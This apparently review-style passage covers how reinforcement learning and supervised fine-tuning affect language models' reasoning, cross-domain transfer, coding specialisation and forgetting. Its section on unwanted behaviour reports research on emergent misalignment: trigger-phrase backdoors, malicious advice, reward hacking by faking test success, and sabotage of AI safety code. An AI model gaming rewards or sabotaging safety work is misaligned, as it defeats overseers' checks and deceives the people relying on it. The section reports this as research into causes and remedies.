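The three models looked equally good before reinforcement learning, but only the model that could already use both strategies could learn to pick the right one for each problem. The other two never acquired the strategy they lacked. Most of the gain came from choosing the right strategy more often, and a smaller part came from carrying out each strategy more accurately.

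Work on other tasks also found limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two mathematical skills separately, often with scores above 69%, usually failed when a problem needed both. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that wrote programs to simulate moving objects went from near zero to 60–70% on new combinations of skills, but stayed near zero on new kinds of motion. The paper suggests that parts of a simulation are easier to combine than steps of mathematical reasoning. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills alone may not be enough for combined tasks.

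### A study with known pre-training data

The Llama and Qwen experiments started from models with unknown training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pre-training a small model from scratch on chains of rules for replacing symbols. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, they report that after reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the base model rarely solved even when given far more attempts.

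Zhang and colleagues used their synthetic arithmetic problems to find out when such gains occur. Their base model had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens, containing only problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, it could solve nearly every problem in that range. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20.

They then trained copies of this model with GRPO on about 200,000 problems each, drawn from different ranges:

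| Operations in the training problems | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7–10 | Too easy: the reward soon levelled off |
| 9–12 | The reward rose substantially |
| 11–14 | The reward rose, and so did pass@128 on problems with 11–14 and 15–20 operations |
| 17–20 | Too hard: the reward stalled |

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every version improved at pass@1 but none did at pass@128. Beyond that range, pass@128 rose by up to 42%, but only when the training problems were just difficult enough. The model trained on 11 to 14 operations also improved on problems with 15 to 20, which appeared in neither training stage. The strict scoring of reasoning steps rules out lucky guesses as the cause of these gains.

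Both sides can be right if this account is correct. Yue and colleagues tested school mathematics, competition problems and programming, which large corpora cover heavily, so their tests would correspond to the 2-to-10 range. Yuan and colleagues used new combinations of known parts, which would correspond to the range just beyond it. The explanation is plausible, but no one can check whether the benchmarks used by Yue and colleagues belong in the 2-to-10 range without the real corpora.

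The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on how much pre-training leaves for the model to learn. When problems from the hard end of the pre-training range made up 20% of the corpus, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. When these problems made up a larger share, the base model was better but reinforcement learning added less.

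### How much exposure a new context needs

Zhang and colleagues also changed the story around the arithmetic. Pre-training included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but school problems with only two. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of both, at every length. When school problems made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training corpus, the model failed to learn the longer ones, even though reinforcement learning included many of them. At 1%, it learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

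The 1% figure is not a general threshold. In another experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pre-training but covered the full range of lengths. Reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone considerably improved the model's performance on school problems. Variety in the rare examples could therefore make up for their small number.

The amount of text on a subject may matter more than its share of the corpus, and the experiments do not separate the two. One per cent of this corpus is 100 million tokens. The same amount would be only 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, but a large model might still learn the basics of the subject from it.

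### Mid-training before reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning needs some initial success, mid-training may be a cheap way to provide it. To compare the two fairly, Zhang and colleagues converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

equivalent tokens = (5/3) × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

The factor of 5/3 arises because reinforcement learning uses 10 operations per parameter for each token (the usual 8, plus 2 for running the reference model), while mid-training uses 6. With 102,400 problems, six attempts at each and 2,048 tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning uses as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

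Under a fixed budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Both stages used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations. Giving reinforcement learning 20% of the budget produced the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while giving it 80% produced the best pass@1 on those with 15 to 20.

At budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, however, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training may mainly reduce the time that a weak model takes up with failed attempts, which would make it less important when compute is plentiful.

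Other experiments also support using SFT before reinforcement learning. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used chains of four string functions, similar to those of Yuan and colleagues. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's score stayed below 3%, even with twice as many tokens. A short round of SFT on combined functions brought the score to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, so most of the gain came from SFT.

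On real mathematics benchmarks, the benefit is smaller. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) taught a model several ways to approach problems before reinforcement learning. Average pass@64 was 48.1%, compared with 44.2% for reinforcement learning alone. In software engineering, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that a mid-trained model led by 2 points on SWE-bench Verified after SFT and by 2.6 points after 20 steps of reinforcement learning. That run was too short to show whether mid-training increases what reinforcement learning can add.

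*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from Zhang and colleagues' results that developers could choose mid-training data for the skills that reinforcement learning will need, as well as for the model's score right after mid-training, much as Ai2 did for Olmo 3.

### From small models to frontier models

Kimi K2 took about 500,000 times as much compute to pre-train as Zhang and colleagues' base model. The problems in their study used only four arithmetic operations, so a single number could measure their difficulty. No single number does this for a frontier model's tasks. A software project might need familiar programming, an unfamiliar library and a plan that lasts for hours, and the model might be able to handle some of these but not others.

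Developers can still find problems at the edge of a model's ability by sampling. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that the smaller model rarely solved and ten that it had failed to solve in those attempts. They trained the smaller model with a little SFT on these solutions, then ran GRPO, and repeated the whole cycle three times.

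Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average compared with the base models, while the new method raised it by 9.8. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about which problems to use. However, the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, as in distillation, so the result does not prove that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities by itself. The test sets included AIME 2024 and 2025, which have only 30 problems each, so one extra solved problem adds 3.3 points to either score.

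*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to test a wider range of model sizes, though only up to 1 billion parameters. It found that reinforcement learning brought out correct moves on hard puzzles that had been nearly absent before, although pass@16 barely changed for the larger models.

Frontier training differs from all these experiments in ways that could favour new abilities. It uses far more compute, and the model often uses tools over many turns. Test results and error messages then provide information that no amount of resampling from the base model would supply. Yue and colleagues suggest that such interaction might overcome the limit they found. On the other hand, frontier pre-training covers far more material, which leaves fewer familiar tasks on which reinforcement learning could add anything at large k. Repeating the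 comparison at frontier scale would require the leading laboratories' unreleased base models.

### Proofs of open problems

In 2026, AI systems solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Their training data could not have contained the proofs, so the systems did more than repeat known solutions. But a new proof may still combine known techniques, and the experiments on composition suggest that reinforcement learning can help models combine them. We cannot tell from the proofs which stage of training supplied the techniques or the ability to combine them.

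They are also weak evidence about the base models without a record of how many attempts each proof took. A system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that a proof checker accepts. In that case pass@k is a practical measure of success, because the checker picks out the correct attempt. If reinforcement learning reduced coverage, the system would then prove fewer theorems.

Long proofs make it hard to maintain one version of the "existing abilities" view, in which the base model could already produce the same answers if sampled enough times. Suppose a proof needs 3,000 correct steps in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 99% to 99.9%. The chance of completing the proof rises from about one in 12 trillion to 5%. Each step was already easy for the base model, but resampling would almost never have produced the whole proof. To tell whether real proofs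 work this way, a laboratory would have to measure how often its base model gets the individual steps right.

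## How far does training in one domain carry over to others?

Reinforcement learning mostly uses mathematics and programming tasks because a program can check the answers. Most people use models for other things, so developers depend on the gains carrying over. In 2025 many researchers adopted the simple rule that reinforcement learning transfers to new tasks and SFT does not. The rule began as the title of a paper, and later experiments have considerably weakened the case for it.

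### New rules for a familiar task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads both text and images. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards by arithmetic to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same checkpoint and used equal compute. The scores under the new rules, in per cent, were:

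| Task | Starting checkpoint | After further SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text (correct steps) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images (correct steps) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning also generalised better than SFT to changes in appearance. Chu and colleagues trained the model on routes in New York and tested it on routes in cities around the world. Its success rate rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with SFT.

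The gains in the card game were much smaller, and they depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. With one round of checking, reinforcement learning improved the score under the new rule by only 0.5 points, compared with 6 points for ten rounds. Reinforcement learning also needed some SFT first, because the base model's output was so rambling that the program could not find an answer to reward.

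SFT's collapse in the navigation task looks like a formatting problem. Picking at random from a handful of directions would get far more than 1.3% of steps right, so the model had probably kept answering with compass directions.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested that explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT on answers alone, a Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves, for example from "up" to "1". When Lin and colleagues kept the renamed moves in the prompt but scored replies by the old names, the model's success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the instructions for naming moves, which had never varied in training.

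Their remedy was to give the moves random names in every training example and to include the reasoning behind each answer. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates on Sokoban, in per cent:

| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Renamed moves (three tests) | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT with varied names | 91 | 84–92 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
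| SFT with varied names and reasoning | 100 | 97–100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| Short SFT, then reinforcement learning | 90 | 55–76 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

Varying the names in training was enough for the model to handle new instructions, but it also needed examples of reasoning to solve harder puzzles. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. The same reinforcement learning recipe got a Llama model to only 43% on ordinary puzzles, so it may have been a weak baseline. Lin and colleagues also took their reasoning examples from a model they had first trained on the task with reinforcement learning, so the SFT model learned partly from the results of reinforcement learning.

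### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that many had gained little outside mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, across sizes and model families.

Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned by SFT from correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other used GRPO, with a reward for the right answer. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

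| Test | Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

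SFT did nearly as well as reinforcement learning in science and slightly better in planning, but it made the model worse at programming and following instructions. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so the score of 2.3% is far worse than guessing and suggests that the model no longer answered in a form that could be scored.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

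A relative gain is the change in score divided by the base model's score, so tests with low starting scores dominate the average. The SFT model's rise on ACPBench counts as a 541% gain, while its 13-point rise on GPQA counts as 31%. The individual scores are a better guide than the model's index for reasoning outside mathematics, which is positive even though the model got worse on two of the four tests.

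SFT transferred poorly partly because training stopped too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics solutions, also from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer. Over eight passes, several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Responses grew longer and then shorter over the same period. Early checkpoints produced long reasoning that kept returning to unproductive approaches, which suggests that the model learned to match the length of the examples before it learned to use their methods.

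Repeating training examples seems to help. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 examples with one pass through 20,000, using the same number of updates. Eight passes gave better results on GPQA (59.9% against 46.8%) and LiveCodeBench (51.7% against 45.4%).

They then changed the content of the examples while keeping their number about the same:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
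|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| The number game Countdown with full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on Countdown, which contains no science, raised the GPQA score by 9 points. Ren and colleagues attribute this to general habits such as checking results and backtracking from dead ends. Better formatting may also account for some of the gain. The model has to be strong enough to benefit. On each test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on the mathematics examples either improved slightly or got worse.

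Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that earlier comparisons were also flawed because they gave reinforcement learning more data than SFT. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each question, whereas SFT typically used one solution. In their experiments, training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with reinforcement learning raised its average score across twelve sets of general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

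Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one solution per question did worse than reinforcement learning. When Hou and colleagues used SFT on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, the results were nearly as good. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts made them equal, perhaps because many wrong answers still contain good intermediate steps. The best mixture did better than reinforcement learning.

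The result suggests that transfer depends more on the training data than on the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. But 90% of that best mixture came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that a developer could have skipped that step. The same reservation applies to Ren and colleagues' result, because their teacher model, Qwen3-32B, had also gone through reinforcement learning.

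Formatting also affects these results. After SFT on one solution per question from a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Much of the gap must therefore reflect whether the model gave a readable answer.

Researchers still disagree. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage in models that process images, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which SFT before reinforcement learning helped weak base models but harmed strong ones. The evidence supports a weaker rule than the original. Reinforcement learning usually transfers better without special care, partly because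 it changes the model less. SFT can match it when the prompts vary, the examples include good reasoning, and training lasts long enough.

### Which domains help each other

Reinforcement learning transfers better to some domains than to others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's inputs or outputs without running it) and tables. For each domain, they trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 problems, and they trained further copies on all 18,000 together.

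Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from another domain. Scores on logic, simulation and table problems improved substantially only with training in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three subjects are common in pre-training data, so reinforcement learning on almost anything can bring out what the model already knows. They could not check this because they did not have the Qwen corpus. Difficulty may also matter, because even within mathematics and programming, scores on the hardest tests improved much less with training in other domains.

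The copies trained on all six domains matched or beat the specialists on most tests. They saw 3,000 problems from each domain, the same number each specialist saw from its own, so the 15,000 problems from other domains did little harm and sometimes helped.

Limiting the mathematics training problems to difficult ones raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.8% to 21.7%. But it lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, from 82.3% to 73.1%.

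Transfer is weaker still when a model has to act in an environment over many turns. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time: an online shop, a search task, a crafting game, a simulated household or a grid world. The training transferred very well within an environment. After the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

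On average across both models and all five environments, training in one environment raised the score there by about 46 points, but raised scores in the others by only 3.4 points. In one case, training the larger model in the grid world cut its shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. The environments use different commands and present information differently, so a habit that helps in one can hurt performance in another. Training on a mixture of environments gave consistently strong results across all five. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained in far more environments, also improved on tools it had never seen.

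*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that training on the puzzle game Sokoban improved performance on simulated science tasks more than training in a realistic household environment did, so realistic environments do not necessarily transfer best. Environments transferred better when their states contained more information and their tasks required more complex planning. SFT or mid-training before reinforcement learning protected existing abilities, but weakened transfer to domains that the SFT or mid-training data did not cover.

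### Specialists and generalists

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on the full Guru set and compared them with open models that other teams had trained for narrower purposes. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter Guru model with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model built on the same base:

| Test | Mathematics specialist | Guru |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.5 | 34.9 |
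| GPQA (science) | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.3 | 90.9 |
| HiTab (tables) | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 0.5 | 45.2 |

The specialist kept a clear lead in its own subject and also did better in science. The two teams used different training data and settings, so specialisation may not explain the whole lead.

A stronger general model can overtake a specialised one. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1, a general reasoning model, with o1-ioi, which OpenAI adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI trained o1-ioi further on programming with reinforcement learning and added a hand-built strategy for choosing which programs to submit.

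The system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It ran them on test inputs that the model had written, and grouped together programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. The table shows ratings on CodeForces, a site that hosts programming contests:

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
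| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 808 |
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 (early checkpoint) | 2724 |

The extra training added 134 points to o1-ioi's score, and the hand-built strategy added another 407. o3, a later general model with more reinforcement learning, scored 510 points above the complete o1-ioi system. On the olympiad problems, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 with 50 submissions per problem, and o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. For each problem, OpenAI simply submitted the 50 of o3's 1,024 programs on which it had used the most compute. During its reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program to check a faster one, which replaced part of the hand-built strategy.

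The comparison was not controlled: o3 had more training, and the checkpoint used for the olympiad had newer data. The result shows that a better general model can outperform an older specialist, but it doesn't rule out gains from specialising o3. Developers still build systems for contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model and a method of refining its answers that the team adapted for IOI 2026.

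OpenAI has more than once replaced a dedicated Codex coding model with a general one. It shut down the original Codex in 2023 in favour of general models, then revived the name in May 2025 with codex-1, based on o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for long software tasks.

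Specialising GPT-5 for agentic coding made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 scored 72.8% at its high setting (Neowin, *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding*), and GPT-5-Codex scored 74.5% (TechRadar, *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex*). Specialisation helped much more on OpenAI's own test of restructuring existing code, where the score rose from 33.9% to 51.3%.

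OpenAI released Codex versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, then merged its coding and general lines. *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes GPT-5.4 as a general model that incorporates the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. In April 2026, OpenAI's Romain Huet confirmed that there had been no separate coding line since GPT-5.4 and that there would be no GPT-5.5-Codex (quoted in Willison, 2026). That month, OpenAI removed four older Codex models from the menu in its Codex software (Vaughan, 2026, *The Codex Model Sunset*).

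Later general releases therefore absorbed the Codex line, but OpenAI has not explained how. It may have added the coding tasks to the general model's reinforcement learning, continued training from a Codex checkpoint, or distilled several models into one, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3. Without a comparison of these methods, outsiders cannot tell whether the general model lost any capability.

### SWE-2: more coding training on a strong general model

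Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, still trains specialist models. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes one made by giving Moonshot's Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning on software tasks. Moonshot had already trained K3 extensively on such tasks, so SWE-2 is a useful test of what further specialisation can add.

Cognition tripled its number of training environments compared with its previous model, SWE-1.7. It also trained every level of reasoning effort in one run, whereas Moonshot had trained separate experts. The reward was

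R = S − λₑ × C

where S is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λₑ is the penalty on cost at effort level e. A high penalty teaches the model to finish cheaply, and a low one lets it spend more on hard problems.

Cognition reported these scores, in per cent. The last column shows how much of K3's deficit against GPT-6 Astra the extra training removed:

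| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra | Deficit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 64% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 89.9 | All |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 57.9 | 16% |

The gains are similar on all four benchmarks, at 4.5 to 5.8 points. They nearly closed the gap with GPT-6 Astra where K3 was already close, but left a gap of more than 30 points on Terminal-Bench 4. This round of coding training did not supply much of what gives GPT-6 Astra its lead there. That lead could come from better pre-training, different reinforcement learning tasks or more of both, but the scores are not enough to tell which.

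The change of starting model seems to have mattered more than the specialisation. Before Cognition trained it, K3 already beat SWE-1.7, a coding specialist, on all four benchmarks, with 68.5% against 37.7% on DeepSWE. SWE-1.7's base model had only about a third as many parameters as K3.

These are the company's own figures, and FrontierCode is its own benchmark. It contains 100 tasks, so the gain there equals about six more tasks solved. The similar gains on the other benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation. All four benchmarks test software work, so the results show that coding training can still improve a strong model at coding, but they do not show whether SWE-2 became better or worse at law, medicine or conversation.

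### When unwanted behaviour carries over

Narrow training can also change behaviour in other domains in ways nobody intended. After Ren and colleagues trained models on mathematics solutions with full reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests much more often. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning had a much smaller effect.

The models had begun to produce justifications for answering, for example that a request was "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with full reasoning, in 31.0% after training without it, and in 6.3% of the base model's responses. Ren and colleagues suggest that the examples taught the models a general habit of working around obstacles, and that the models then treated their own refusals as obstacles too.

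In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, where the original GPT-4o almost never did, and about 6% of the time on a broader set.

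The effect did not appear in two control experiments, one using secure code and the other using the same insecure code but with the user asking for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The insecure code was identical, so the difference must come from what the examples suggest about the assistant's intentions. In another version, the model was trained on examples that contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. It then misbehaved only when that phrase appeared, so a safety test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

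The leading explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. An easy way for further training to make sabotaged code more likely is to make a malicious character more likely, which also changes the model's answers to other questions. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. It identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them.

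A related explanation is that the general change is easier to learn than the narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice and had to penalise changes in behaviour elsewhere to confine the harm to medicine. Without the penalty, the models tended to learn the general change, which fitted the examples more efficiently.

Both experiments used deliberately harmful examples, but Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that ordinary-looking reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit early with a code that the test software reads as success. Anthropic gave a pre-trained model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding environments from its own production training that were vulnerable to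 them.

Once the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to the training tasks. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. The experiment shows that this broader misbehaviour can develop without any examples of it in the training data, but not how often it does so in normal training, because Anthropic gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose the vulnerable environments.

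The most direct remedy is to fix the environments so that cheating earns no reward, but developers may not find every flaw. Correcting the model afterwards can also work. The OpenAI researchers took a model like Betley and colleagues' and restored its normal behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred good examples. Anthropic had less success using ordinary preference training on conversations. Its model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in some tasks where it used tools. More varied safety training, which included such tasks, worked better.

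Anthropic also tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. This method, called inoculation prompting, reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in nearly every attempt. Like the computer security class in the earlier experiment, the instruction gives the model an innocent reason for the behaviour, so learning to cheat no longer pushes the model towards a malicious character. The developer still has to remove the cheating separately.

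## What does specialising cost, and what limits the loss?

Training a model for one purpose can make it worse at others. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT. After training on human preferences, the model followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension, choosing a sensible ending for a story, and translating French into English.

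OpenAI reduced the tax by mixing some pre-training back in. Each update combined the usual PPO step with a step of ordinary next-token prediction, so training maximised

average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's response, r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and z is a passage from the pre-training corpus. The constant β sets the penalty for drifting from π₀, and γ sets the weight of the pre-training text. Mixing in pre-training text greatly reduced the performance losses without making people like the responses less, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. Raising β alone worked less well.

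Further training on any narrow material, such as code or company documents, can cause the same kind of loss as alignment training. Researchers now usually call this forgetting. Some apparent forgetting is format specialisation, where the model still has the ability but answers in the wrong form.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under SFT and under reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool calls, and measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Both methods used the same prompts. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

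A training method can seem to cause little forgetting only because it has taught the model little, so the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning raised the new score while barely changing the old ones, whereas every gain from SFT came with a substantial drop in the old scores, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same trade-off when the team tested it on opening and closing drawers.

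The SFT examples for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1, so some of the loss could reflect a new style of answering. But the models' internal representations also changed. Their similarity to the original model's representations, measured on random Wikipedia paragraphs with a maximum score of 1, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues turned to a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It learned to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the right kind, and they measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. They then checked how well various measures of change predicted the forgetting. R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for:

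| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the original model from the tuned one, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between distributions) | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in the weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

For the language models, the KL divergence gave an R² of 0.71, so noise or other causes account for more than a quarter of the variation. The divergence is still a convenient warning sign, because a developer can compute it from the new task alone, without testing every old ability.

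Two further experiments suggest that the distance matters more than the algorithm. When the team used SFT to train the small network on correct labels calculated to be closest to its existing predictions, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off.

Reinforcement learning keeps the model close to the original because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry questions to test whether it instead causes less forgetting because the model also learns from wrong answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while a method that used right and wrong answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

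### Two equally accurate solutions

An invented example shows how two solutions can be equally accurate but lie at different distances from the base model. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, which might be two valid ways of solving an equation. The base model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Both tuned models below are right 90% of the time:

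| | A | B | Wrong | KL(base‖tuned) | KL(tuned‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned model 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Tuned model 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 1.55 |

Model 1 still prefers A four to one, as the base model does. A developer would get something like it by sampling many answers from the base model and training it on the correct ones, since four-fifths of those use A. Model 2 could result from SFT on a textbook that always uses B. The textbook's solutions are correct, but training on them makes the model stop using A, which already worked.

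Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the accurate solution with the smallest KL(tuned‖base). However, the best predictor of forgetting was KL(base‖tuned), so the theorem does not directly apply to the empirical result, though both divergences rank these two models the same way. The theorem also does not explain why a large shift on the new task damages old abilities.

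The language-model comparison used only a 3-billion-parameter model, but SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off at 7 and 14 billion parameters.

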